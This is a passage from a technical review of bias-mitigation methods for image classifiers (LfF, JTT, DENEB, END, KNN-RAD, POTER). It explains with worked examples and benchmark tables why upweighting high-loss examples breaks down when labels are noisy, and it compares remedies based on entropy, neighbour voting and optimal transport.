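| No | Yes | Yes | 66.47% | 55.60% |
| Yes | No | No | 89.06% | 57.47% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 95.94% | 63.40% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 97.52% | 76.80% |

Unless its second network starts as a copy of the biased one, DPR gains almost nothing from its other two parts. This is surprising, since LfF and JTT improve on ordinary training without such a copy. When DPR does copy the biased network, GCE adds about six or seven points on both datasets, which supports using GCE to train the biased network even when a different rule turns the failures into weights.

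The varied images matter most on BFFHQ. Without them, DPR scored 63.40%, below DisEnt's 66.00%, so its lead depends on the added variety at least as much as on the sampling rule. Random colour changes also directly weaken the shortcut in Colored MNIST, but they could explain little of the result there, because the varied images added less than two points.

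## When the hard examples are mislabelled

LfF gives more weight to the images that the biased network gets wrong. In clean data these are mostly bias-conflicting examples, but mislabelled images also produce a high loss. Wrong labels are common in practice. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) puts their share in human-annotated image datasets at up to 40%.

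### Why W cannot separate them

To a network that uses only colour, a correctly labelled red 3 and a red 7 mislabelled "3" are both red images labelled "3". It predicts 7 for both and has the same high loss on each, so the biased network's contribution to W can't distinguish the correct label from the wrong one.

The debiased network's loss differs a little more between the red 3 and the mislabelled 7. In the worked example, f_B gave the red 3's label a probability of 0.02 and f_D gave it 0.3, so W was 0.76. Suppose that for the mislabelled 7, f_B gives the label "3" a probability of 0.005 and f_D gives it 0.05. f_B's probability is slightly lower than for the red 3 because a real biased network learns something about shape. The losses are 5.30 and 3.00, so W is 5.30/8.30, or about 0.64. That is below the red 3's weight, but still 33 times the weight of a correctly labelled green 3.

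Even this small difference disappears as f_D memorises the wrong label:

| Probability f_D gives to the label | W for a red 3 labelled "3" | W for a red 7 labelled "3" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

On clean data, this rise keeps the emphasis on bias-conflicting images. On noisy data, it does the same for memorised errors.

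GCE's tolerance of wrong labels doesn't help, because it protects only f_B, the network that GCE trains. GCE stops f_B from fitting wrong labels, so f_B's loss on those examples stays high, which raises their weight W. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari et al., 2024) makes the same point about methods that retrain on a first network's errors. When a noise-robust first network correctly predicts a class other than the wrong label, the mismatch puts the example in the error set used for retraining.

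A few wrong labels do escape. A red 3 labelled "7" matches its colour, so f_B fits it easily and W is low.

### Ten errors for each useful example

Mislabelled examples can outnumber bias-conflicting ones. In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, Ahn and Yun (2022) used a Colored MNIST training set of 54,000 images, 1% of them bias-conflicting. They replaced the labels of 10% of the images with digits drawn at random from all ten. About one in ten of the new labels is correct by chance, so about 9% of all the labels are wrong.

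The table shows the expected counts and, if the images in the worked examples are typical, each group's share of the total pull on f_D early in training.

| Images | Number | Share of pull, ordinary training | Share of pull, LfF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aligned, correct label | 48,649 | 79.7% | 10.5% |
| Bias-conflicting, correct label | 491 | 1.4% | 7.3% |
| Wrong label | 4,860 | 18.9% | 82.2% |

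There are about ten mislabelled images for each correctly labelled bias-conflicting one. LfF's weighting increases the bias-conflicting images' share of the total training weight about fivefold, but it also raises the mislabelled images' share from a fifth to four-fifths. With clean labels, the same weighting would give the bias-conflicting images 41% of the total.

Oh and colleagues prove a related result for a linear classifier with two classes and many binary features. If a share η of the labels is wrong, then among the share θ of examples with the highest error, at least min(1, η/θ) are mislabelled, apart from a term that shrinks as the number of features grows. For example, if 10% of labels are wrong, nearly all of the 5% of examples with the highest error are mislabelled, and so are at least half of the top 20%. However, every feature in this model helps to predict the true label, and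 together they almost always reveal it. Correctly labelled examples therefore don't stay hard, so the theorem doesn't cover data where mislabelled and bias-conflicting examples are both hard.

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured that competition in JTT's error set of misclassified examples. They added mislabelled images to Waterbirds so that these made up 1% or 2% of the training set. The error set contained about 98% of these images, 95% of the water birds on land and 5% of the images in the two largest groups. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, no rule based on the loss can distinguish planted examples from real minority ones.

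Extra information can help distinguish mislabelled examples from correctly labelled hard ones. For example, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a carefully labelled set to guide the weights, and reports that almost all mislabelled minority examples then get weights close to zero.

### LfF and its relatives on noisy data

Ahn and Yun tested several methods on four datasets with noisy labels. They tuned each method over 30 trials, using a validation set with the same bias and noise as the training data, and averaged the results over three runs. The first percentage in each Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 heading is the share of bias-conflicting images, and the second is the share of redrawn labels. The scores are unbiased test accuracies.

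| Method | Colored MNIST, 1% and 10% | Colored MNIST, 5% and 50% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% and 10% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% and 50% | BAR, 10% redrawn | BFFHQ, 10% redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.24% | 70.13% | 25.43% | 31.86% | 54.37% | 71.38% |
| LfF | 29.87% | 57.97% | 24.51% | 29.68% | 53.62% | 54.35% |
| DisEnt | 31.49% | 69.20% | 22.52% | 28.35% | 55.80% | 67.44% |
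| JTT | 63.24% | 77.16% | 23.75% | 24.52% | 55.67% | 70.18% |
| GCE alone | 19.52% | 73.45% | 24.96% | 30.72% | 56.39% | 68.45% |

LfF does worse than ordinary training in every column. The gaps on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BAR are small compared with the variation between runs, but those on Colored MNIST are 9 and 12 percentage points. DisEnt, which uses LfF's score, also does worse than ordinary training everywhere except on BAR.

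The largest drop is on BFFHQ, where Ahn and Yun made gender the target attribute and age the shortcut, the reverse of the version described earlier. With two classes, a redrawn label is correct half the time, so only about 5% of the labels were wrong. This still lowered LfF's accuracy to 54.35%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Ahn and Yun also plotted the scores that each method gave to the training images, using the weights from the end of training for LfF and DisEnt. For LfF, DisEnt and JTT, the scores of correctly labelled bias-conflicting images overlapped with those of mislabelled images of either kind, so no threshold could keep the correctly labelled bias-conflicting images and drop the mislabelled ones.

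### Classifiers that do worse than guessing

Some failures are too severe for simple confusion to explain. Oh and colleagues flipped each training label in Waterbirds and CelebA with a fixed probability. They then measured worst-group accuracy, with hair colour as the target in CelebA:

| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
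| | LfF | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| | JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| | LfF | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| | JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |

At 10% noise, LfF's average accuracy on CelebA also fell, from 87.1% to 21.7%. Random guessing would score 50% on this two-class task, so the network had learned to give the wrong answer for most people.

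The weights can cause this reversal. At 10% noise, one dark-haired woman is labelled "blond" for every nine labelled correctly. If the mislabelled picture has more than nine times the weight of a correctly labelled one, the weighted data favour "blond" for pictures of this kind. LfF's weights can easily differ by more than that, as the 33-fold gap in the worked example shows. In these experiments, JTT added 50 copies of each example in its error set.

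LfF also corrects such a reversal poorly. Because f_D's own loss is in the denominator of W, correctly labelled examples lose weight as f_D gets worse at classifying them. If the probability that f_D gives to a green 3's correct label falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the image's weight falls from 0.019 to 0.004.

LfF's weighting may have had little effect on Waterbirds, so the results there are less reassuring than they look. Oh and colleagues set q to 0.001, which makes GCE almost identical to cross-entropy, and without added noise LfF beat ordinary training by only 2.3 points. On CelebA, with the same q, LfF beat ordinary training by 30 points, but its performance collapsed as soon as they added noise.

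### Why JTT does well on Colored MNIST

JTT beats ordinary training by 24 points in Ahn and Yun's first Colored MNIST setting, although its error set must contain thousands of mislabelled examples. Ahn and Yun don't explain this result, but the number of classes probably matters.

With ten classes, the wrong labels are spread over nine digits. About 91% of the green 3s are labelled "3", and each of the other digits appears on only about 1%. JTT would have to add more than 90 copies of each error before any wrong digit became more common than the right one. Ahn and Yun tried 1, 10, 20, 50 and 100 copies, and most of these values are below that limit. In the second setting, 55% of the labels are correct and each wrong digit has 5%. The limit falls to about 11 copies, and JTT's lead is only seven points.

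LfF has no such limit. If f_B gives a green 3's label a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.99, the image's weight falls to 0.002, and the mislabelled 7 counts more than 300 times as much as the green 3. GCE pushes f_B toward this kind of confidence.

The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since JTT did worse than ordinary training on Corrupted CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. Digits are also easier to learn. Stromberg and colleagues tested two later methods, RAD and SELF, on a two-class version of Colored MNIST in which 10% of the images were bias-conflicting. RAD gives extra weight to the examples that a heavily regularised model misclassifies, and SELF retrains only on misclassified examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.41% to 88.78% for RAD and from 92.04% to 90.58% for SELF, but both methods failed badly on photographs.

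### Removing noise also removes the exceptions

Methods for noisy labels assume that a high loss means a wrong label, which is the opposite of what LfF assumes. In Co-teaching, two networks train together, and each chooses low-loss examples for the other to train on. DivideMix splits the training set into examples that appear clean and examples that appear mislabelled, then ignores the labels of the second group.

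Ahn and Yun ran several methods for removing mislabelled examples on a biased training set with almost 5,000 wrong labels. Nearly all the methods removed almost every wrong label, but they also removed many bias-conflicting images. When Ahn and Yun multiplied the loss on each bias-conflicting image by 50, the networks learned these images, and the methods could remove the wrong labels while keeping them in the training set. In practice, nobody could do this without knowing which images are bias-conflicting, but the result suggests that a method should emphasise those images before it removes the wrong labels.

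In the first Colored MNIST setting, DivideMix scored 20.48%, about half the score of ordinary training. Co-teaching did slightly better than ordinary training, at 41.89%.

GCE alone has a less abrupt version of the same problem, because it reduces the influence of hard examples instead of discarding them. Its accuracy of 19.52% in the first setting is not far above the 10% that a network using only colour would score. LfF uses GCE to produce this behaviour in its biased network, but the same behaviour is harmful in a network that someone intends to use.

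In the second setting, GCE scored 73.45% and ordinary training scored 70.13%. This setting has about 1,485 correctly labelled bias-conflicting images instead of 491, so a network has more chance to learn shape early. GCE then reinforces shape as well as colour, and its noise tolerance helps with the 45% of labels that are wrong. But the gain is uncertain, because GCE's standard deviation over the three runs was 7.62 points.

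Security researchers have the same problem with planted examples. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested a defence that removes outliers during training. It removed minority examples along with the planted ones, and worst-group accuracy fell from 55% to 41%. Combining the defence with a method like JTT didn't solve the problem, because a strict defence removed too many minority examples and a lenient one left planted examples for that method to amplify.

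### Newer methods under uniform noise

Later methods that rely on the loss have the same weakness. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, AFR, alongside Group DRO. AFR trains an ordinary network, then retrains its last layer with more weight on the examples the network fits poorly. The table shows worst-group accuracy as the share of flipped labels rises.

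| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| | AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| | AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 69.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% | 50.1% |
| | AFR | 66.2% | 64.6% | 65.4% | 63.3% |

Correct shortcut labels don't protect Group DRO from errors in the class labels. Waterbirds has 3,498 land birds on land and only 56 water birds on land. Flipping 10% of the bird labels adds about 350 mislabelled land birds to the water birds on land and leaves about 50 real ones. If Group DRO forms its groups from the given labels, about seven-eighths of that group is mislabelled.

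AFR still performs well on CivilComments because it largely stops emphasising hard examples. Jo and colleagues explain that weighting these examples heavily lowers validation accuracy, so tuning selects nearly uniform weights. AFR also balances the two classes. Toxic comments are rare in every group, so class balancing is most of the correction required on this dataset.

SELF is more fragile, because it retrains only on misclassified examples and prioritises those with the highest loss. Jo and colleagues measured its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 14.7% with 20% noise. Stromberg and colleagues found that it fell from 92.83% to 7.58% with just 10% noise, and that RAD's fell from 83.89% to zero on CelebA with 20% noise. Accuracy collapsed in both of these tests even though the original networks had trained on clean data and only the retraining data contained errors.

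Some evidence suggests that giving more weight to high-loss examples can help even when some labels are wrong. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests such a method on CIFAR-10 with 10% and 20% of the labels corrupted. The method did better than a variant that gave extra weight to random examples. The paper's explanation is that the loss on a mislabelled example varies erratically during training, while the loss on an under-represented example stays high, so mislabelled examples rarely dominate the selection for long.

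This may be true of ordinary networks, but the experiment had no planted shortcut, so it had no bias-conflicting examples to compete with the errors. The explanation also fits LfF poorly, because as long as GCE stops the biased network from fitting wrong labels, its loss on them stays high too.

### Errors concentrated in minority groups

The experiments so far spread errors evenly over the training set. Real errors may be more common in unusual examples, so Jo and colleagues also flipped labels only in the minority groups. In Waterbirds these were water birds on land and land birds on water, and in CelebA they were blond men.

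They tested KNN-RAD, which Stromberg and colleagues designed for noisy labels. It replaces each label with the majority label among the most similar images, then applies RAD. The table shows KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy.

| Labels flipped in the minority groups | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| 20% | 77.5% | 76.9% |
| 30% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 70.4% |
| 50% | 17.9% | 73.0% |
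| 60% | 7.5% | 63.7% |

The two minority groups in Waterbirds contain only 240 images, so flipping 60% of their labels mislabels just 3% of the training set. KNN-RAD scored 7.5% with these errors, but 68.9% when 30% of all labels were wrong. The overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage the errors will do. Voting among neighbours works when most labels in each neighbourhood are correct, but in a small group that is mostly mislabelled, it can replace correct labels with wrong ones.

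These errors would affect LfF differently from uniform noise. When someone labels a water bird on land as a land bird, the wrong label matches the background. The biased network fits the example easily, so its weight W is low. The error hides a bias-conflicting example instead of adding a false one. At 60% noise, about 22 of the 56 water birds on land would still have the correct label, and LfF would give those a high weight. LfF might work better under this kind of noise than under uniform noise, provided enough correct examples remain. Jo and colleagues did not test it.

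### Errors already in the benchmarks

Some standard benchmarks contain wrong labels before anyone adds noise. Jo and colleagues point out that their two-class version of Colored MNIST has 25% label noise by design. The ten-class version by Nam and colleagues instead takes its labels directly from MNIST. Even a perfect digit classifier would match only about 75% of the labels in the two-class version, so Group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 73.1% there is close to the maximum. JTT scored 67.3% and AFR 53.5%.

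Waterbirds also contains some mislabelled birds, as Jo and colleagues note from earlier work. Even a low error rate could matter, because the smallest group, water birds on land, is so small. If 1.6% of the land birds on land were labelled as water birds, the training set would contain as many false water birds on land as real ones.

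## Telling bias-conflicting examples from mislabelled ones

Bias-conflicting and mislabelled examples both have a high loss, so the network's error on the given label is not enough to separate them. Researchers have tried using the network's prediction without comparing it to the given label, the labels of similar images, and a small set of examples that people have checked. They have also tried finer measures of how an example affects training, but those still depend on the given label.

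### Gradients and self-influence

Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient*, replaced LfF's weight with the norm of each image's gradient. Their method, PGD, first trains a biased network with GCE at q = 0.7. It then computes each training image's cross-entropy gradient with respect to the last layer's weights. The second network starts as a copy of the first and trains on images drawn with probability proportional to their gradient norms.

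The argument for PGD is that a gradient has many entries and so holds more information than a single loss value. However, PGD keeps only the gradient's length, which for the last layer (ignoring its constant terms) is

gradient length = |p − y| × |h|

where p is the list of predicted probabilities, y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and h is the list of features that the last layer receives. In the worked examples, |p − y| is about 1.39 for the red 3, 1.41 for the mislabelled 7 and 0.01 for a green 3. The features h come from the image alone, so their size has no direct link to whether the label is correct. PGD would therefore draw the mislabelled 7 about as often as the red 3.

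PGD works well on correctly labelled data. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting images, it scored 42.02%, compared with 33.33% for LfF and 25.94% for ordinary training. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, using GCE instead of cross-entropy raised PGD's accuracy from 91.19% to 96.88%. Ahn and colleagues assume that all labels are correct and leave mislabelled examples to future work.

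Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, began with a standard tool for finding mislabelled data. Self-influence estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if the network had trained without it:

self-influence = gᵀH⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the example's loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If a picture of a dog has the label "cat", all the other pictures of dogs point to a different answer, so removing this one raises its loss sharply. A correctly labelled dog stays predictable from the others.

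When Jung and colleagues applied this score to four biased datasets in the usual way, usually fewer than 25% of the images it selected were bias-conflicting. They explain that a seagull in a desert still looks like the seagulls by the sea, so a trained network can partly predict its label from those other seagulls. The score worked better after only five epochs of training with GCE, when the network had learned little besides the shortcut. Their method trains three networks from different random weights, takes the 100 highest-scoring images in each class for each network, and keeps the images that all three select. It then uses this small set to fine-tune a biased network.

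Mislabelled images would probably make up most of that set. In the first Colored MNIST setting of Ahn and Yun, each class has about 486 wrong labels and 49 correctly labelled bias-conflicting images. If both kinds scored equally high, only about nine of the top 100 would be useful. Repeating the selection wouldn't help, because the mislabelled images would score high every time.

Although the late score is weak, comparing it with the early score might still separate bias-conflicting images from mislabelled ones. As the network learns the target attribute, the self-influence of a bias-conflicting image should fall, while that of a mislabelled image should stay high. This needs a test on data that contain both.

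### Uncertainty instead of error

Another option is to leave the given label out of the score. Oh and colleagues use the entropy of the network's prediction:

entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is zero when the network is certain and highest when it gives every class the same probability. For their simplified linear model, Oh and colleagues prove that the examples with the highest entropy mostly have features that fit their true class poorly. They also show that wrong labels are no more common among these examples than in the whole training set, unlike among the examples with the highest loss.

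A real network can break this pattern in two ways. When it starts to memorise a wrong label, its prediction for that image splits between two classes, which raises the entropy. An overconfident network can also assign high probability to the wrong class for a bias-conflicting image, which makes the entropy low.

Oh and colleagues designed their method, END, around these two problems. Its first network trains with mean absolute error, which resists memorisation, plus a penalty for low entropy. END adds random noise to each weight update and averages the predictions from several points in training to get a steadier estimate of uncertainty. It then fits a gamma distribution to the entropies, picks the images in the upper tail, and adds 50 or 100 copies of each to the training set. The final network trains on this set with ordinary cross-entropy.

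With no added noise, END's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.8%, slightly below JTT's. At 30% noise, END's was still 81.8%, while JTT's had fallen sharply. The next table shows worst-group accuracy at 30% noise when Oh and colleagues removed parts of the first network's training.

| Training of END's first network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error and entropy penalty | 81.8% | 77.8% |
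| Mean absolute error only | 57.0% | 75.7% |
| Entropy penalty only | 45.9% | 61.8% |
| Neither | 71.6% | 61.1% |

All four versions did far better than JTT, so most of the gain comes from using entropy in place of error. The two additions, mean absolute error and an entropy penalty, are harder to assess. On Waterbirds, using only one of them gave a lower score than using neither. Oh and colleagues attribute the low score with mean absolute error alone to overconfidence, but on CelebA, adding the entropy penalty to mean absolute error raised the score by only two points.

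END also selects many images that are not bias-conflicting. At 30% noise on Waterbirds, up to 30% of the images it selected were from the minority groups, which make up 5% of the training set. The rest were mostly bias-aligned images for which the network's predictions were uncertain. Extra copies of those do little harm as long as most of their labels are correct.

Oh and colleagues also tested END on natural noise, using the Davis dataset. It contains laboratory measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, and these measurements vary with the experimental conditions. The worst group's mean squared error was 0.860 with ordinary training, 0.785 with END and 1.196 with training that emphasised the examples with the highest loss. These differences are suggestive at best, since the standard deviation for ordinary training was 0.14.

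### DENEB

Ahn and Yun also use entropy, but train the first network differently and return GCE to its original job. Their method, DENEB, works as follows:

1. Train a first network on all the images with cross-entropy for 5 or 10 epochs.
2. At the start of each later epoch, fit a Gaussian mixture to the losses. This describes them as a blend of two bell curves, one for low losses and one for high losses. Train only on images that probably belong to the low-loss curve.
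3. Compute the entropy of the first network's prediction for every image, including those it did not train on.
4. Train a second network with GCE on batches in which each image appears with probability proportional to its entropy.

The pseudocode for step 2 uses the full training set, but the written description uses the low-loss subset, and the method depends on using the subset. Most low-loss images are bias-aligned and correctly labelled, so the first network cannot memorise the label "3" for a particular mislabelled red 7. When the network is given that image in step 3, colour and shape both indicate 7, so its prediction is confident and the entropy is low.

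The prediction for a red 3 has high entropy only if the network detects that the digit's colour and shape indicate different labels. The table shows some possible predictions, with any remaining probability spread evenly over the other digits.

| Image | Prediction | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Green 3 labelled "3" | 0.99 for 3 | 0.08 |
| Red 7 labelled "3" | 0.99 for 7 | 0.08 |
| Red 3, if the network has learned some shape | 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 3 | 0.67 |
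| Red 3, if the network uses only colour | 0.99 for 7 | 0.08 |

The last row shows a weakness of any entropy score. LfF works best when its first network predicts from color alone, but such a network would be as confident on a red 3 as on a red 7. DENEB needs a network that is very confident when the two attributes agree and uncertain when they don't. In Ahn and Yun's tests on Colored MNIST, entropy still separated bias-conflicting from bias-aligned images whether or not the labels were correct, so their first network must have learned something about shape.

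If all images were like those in the first three rows, sampling by entropy would raise the bias-conflicting share of each batch from 1% to about 8%. If the first network gave bias-aligned images a probability of 0.999, the share would be about 40%. In both cases, about 9% of the labels in a batch would be wrong, as in the full training set. Under LfF's weighting, mislabelled images supplied 82% of the pull.

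GCE can reduce the effect of the remaining label errors. Once bias-conflicting images are common enough for the second network to learn shape, the network gives their labels a high probability, so GCE mainly suppresses the wrong labels. Ahn and Yun tried several noise-robust methods in this step, and GCE worked best.

The table compares unbiased test accuracy for DENEB, ordinary training and the best of the other debiasing and noise-robust methods they tested.

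| Dataset, bias-conflicting images, redrawn labels | Ordinary training | Best other method | DENEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 1%, 10% | 39.24% | 63.24% (JTT) | 91.81% |
| Colored MNIST, 5%, 50% | 70.13% | 77.16% (JTT) | 94.55% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1%, 10% | 25.43% | 25.14% (Co-teaching) | 26.05% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5%, 50% | 31.86% | 30.84% (ELR+) | 35.32% |
| BAR, 10% redrawn | 54.37% | 56.39% (GCE) | 62.30% |
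| BFFHQ, 10% redrawn | 71.38% | 72.20% (DivideMix) | 75.24% |

DENEB more than doubles the accuracy of ordinary training in the first row, but in the third it gains only 0.6 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The temperature, a constant that divides the network's scores before DENEB computes entropy, may explain the small gain. For Corrupted CIFAR-10, it was tuned to 10, the highest value available. At that setting, a prediction with 99% confidence before this division has an entropy of 2.27, while complete uncertainty gives 2.30. Unless the network's scores are much further apart than in this example, every image has nearly the same chance of selection, and DENEB does little more than train with GCE.

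The tuning may be partly responsible, because Ahn and Yun used a biased validation set, on which a network that follows the shortcut is right 99% of the time apart from label errors. But the same temperature came with a gain of 3.5 points in the fourth row, so the sampling may still have had some effect.

DENEB takes longer than ordinary training, but not prohibitively long. On Colored MNIST, its steps took about 15 minutes in total, compared with 6 minutes for an ordinary network.

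### Correcting labels by vote

Stromberg and colleagues repair the given labels rather than avoiding them. Before applying RAD or SELF, they replace each image's label with the majority label among the k images with the most similar features, using the features a trained network computes just before its last layer.

Voting works because independent errors rarely form a majority. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and all of an image's neighbours belong to its own class. With 11 neighbours, the vote goes wrong about 8% of the time, and with 31 neighbours only about 1%. An earlier theoretical bound on the error of nearest-neighbour classifiers shows the same effect. With two classes and a noise rate of p, it includes the term

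p / ((1 − 2p)√k)

which shrinks as k grows. Another term increases with k, because the extra neighbours are less similar to the image. Stromberg and colleagues tried between 5 and 31 neighbours on Waterbirds and found that noisier labels needed a larger k. On their two-class Colored MNIST, where each class forms several separate clusters, they had to use fewer neighbours, since some clusters lie closer to the wrong class than to their own.

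Correcting noisy labels helps more than making the first network robust to them. When Stromberg and colleagues trained RAD's first model with a noise-robust loss without correcting the labels, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 79.33% without noise to 46.45% at 20% noise. KNN-RAD, which corrects the labels, still reached 82.29%.

These results depend on good features, and Stromberg and colleagues took theirs from networks trained on clean labels. When Jo and colleagues tested KNN-RAD with noise in the whole training process, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 30% noise was 18 points below the 86.90% in the original paper. They attribute the smaller gains to the loss of the clean network, though the two papers may differ in other details. Features from a biased network are a particular risk because they may place a water bird pictured on land among the land birds. The vote would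 then replace its correct label with a wrong one.

### POTER

Jo and colleagues' own method, POTER, uses optimal transport, a way of measuring how far apart two collections of points are, to compare the training images with a small reference set in which people have labelled both the bird and the background. If each training image is a pile of sand and each reference image is a hole, with just enough sand to fill all the holes, optimal transport finds the way to fill them that moves the sand the least total distance.

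The cost of moving sand from training image i to reference image j is

c_ij = squared distance between their features, if their labels match, and infinite otherwise

The features come from a network pretrained on other data, such as ImageNet. Because of the infinite cost, POTER solves a separate problem for each class. Without that cost, POTER could match a water bird on water to a reference picture of a land bird on water because both have water backgrounds, which would make a strongly bias-aligned image look useful.

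POTER doesn't need the transport plan itself, only a number f_i for each training image, called its dual potential. This measures how much the total cost would rise if the pile at image i were slightly larger. Within a class, the potentials are the solution to

maximise (average of f_i) + (average of g_j), subject to f_i + g_j ≤ c_ij for every pair

where g_j is the corresponding number for reference image j. In practice, POTER solves a slightly smoothed version, which is much faster. An image has a high potential if it lies far from the reference images, or if so many similar training images surround it that they overfill the nearby holes.

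The weight of each image is then

w_i = exp(−f_i/τ) / Σ exp(−f_j/τ)

This weighting exactly solves a trade-off between favouring images with low potentials and keeping the weights close to uniform, with τ setting the balance. If one image's potential is 2.3τ lower than another's, it gets ten times the weight. POTER then rescales the weights so that each class has the same total, caps the largest ones, and trains a single network on images sampled by weight. The paper standardises the potentials around their median, then sets τ to a multiple of the median potential. This would normally make τ zero, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the released code.

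For Waterbirds, the basic reference set contains 466 land birds on water and 133 water birds on land. A training image labelled "water bird" can match only the water birds on land. A real water bird on land matches them well and gets a high weight. A water bird on water has the wrong background, and a mislabelled land bird on land has the wrong bird, so both tend to get low weights. Without added noise, the average weight was 10.19 for water birds on land and 1.87 for water birds on water, where 1 is the average over all images.

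The next table shows worst-group accuracy when label errors are spread evenly. Jo and colleagues took the figures for END from Oh and colleagues and ran the other two methods themselves.

| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| | KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| | POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
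| CelebA | END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |
| | KNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| | POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

POTER has the highest accuracy in every noisy column, although END is nearly as accurate on CelebA at 30% noise. On CivilComments, POTER's accuracy falls from 71.0% to 63.1% at 30% noise, about the same as KNN-RAD and AFR.

Its advantage is clearest when the errors are all in the minority groups, the kind of noise that defeated KNN-RAD on Waterbirds:

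| Labels flipped in the minority groups | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POTER, Waterbirds | 90.0% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 78.3% |
| POTER, CelebA | 90.6% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 84.8% |

POTER handles these errors easily. It can match a water bird on land labelled "land bird" only to land birds on water, so both the bird and the background differ from the reference and the example gets a low weight. Correctly labelled water birds on land still match their references, however few remain.

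Jo and colleagues used only bias-conflicting references for errors in the minority groups, and equal numbers of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting references for evenly spread errors. A user may not know which kind of error a dataset has, and these results don't show how much harm the wrong reference set would do.

The reference set can be small or imperfect. On Waterbirds without added training noise, POTER scored 89.8% with about 60 reference images. It scored 82.5% after Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the reference labels, so that about 60% of the reference images labelled "water bird" showed land birds. It also scored 89.3% without background labels, using the whole validation set as the reference. That version benefits from the design of the Waterbirds validation set, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

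Optimal transport gives better weights than closeness to the reference set alone. When Jo and colleagues instead based the weights on the distance to the nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7%. Many training images can be close to the same few references, but optimal transport limits how much of the training set can be matched to each one. Once the features are available, the calculation takes less than five seconds, even on CelebA.

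It is harder to tell how much of POTER's success comes from the reference images themselves. The Waterbirds validation set has more than twice as many water birds on land as the training set, and all have clean labels. A simple alternative is to retrain a network's last layer on such images. Jo and colleagues compare POTER with a method of this type, DFR, but only in a version that takes its balanced data from the training set.

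### What each method must be given

None of these methods needs an exact noise rate, but they differ in how much other information they require.

| Method | Clean class labels | Shortcut labels | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD and self-influence | Assumed for the whole training set | None | None |
| DENEB | None | None | A first network that is unsure about bias-conflicting images |
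| END | Not specified for the validation set | Validation set, for tuning | Reliable estimates of uncertainty |
| KNN-RAD | Separate set, for tuning | Validation set, for tuning | Features that group images by class, and ideally a rough noise rate for choosing k |
| POTER | Validation set, for the reference and tuning | Validation set, for the reference and tuning | Pretrained features, and a reference set suited to the kind of noise |

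Someone who can label a few hundred images for both class and shortcut has good reason to prefer POTER, which held up best under both kinds of noise. However, this gives up LfF's original aim of working without shortcut labels. DENEB needs no shortcut labels, even for tuning, but its largest gains are on Colored MNIST, where the shortcut is extremely easy to learn. Jo and colleagues did not include DENEB in their comparison, and Ahn and Yun reported no results for it on Waterbirds or CelebA, so the two methods have no directly comparable scores.

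## Weak shortcuts, tuning and later comparisons

LfF can do worse than ordinary training even when every label is correct. It needs a shortcut that covers most of the training set, and the user must be right that the quickly learned feature is the unwanted one. Researchers have since tested LfF on data that only partly meets these conditions, and their results also depend heavily on how they choose when to stop training.

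### When exceptions are common

Lee and colleagues varied the share of bias-conflicting training images in BFFHQ, where the task is to recognise age and the shortcut is gender. The table gives average accuracy over five runs on a test set of only bias-conflicting images.

| Training method | 0.5% bias-conflicting | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
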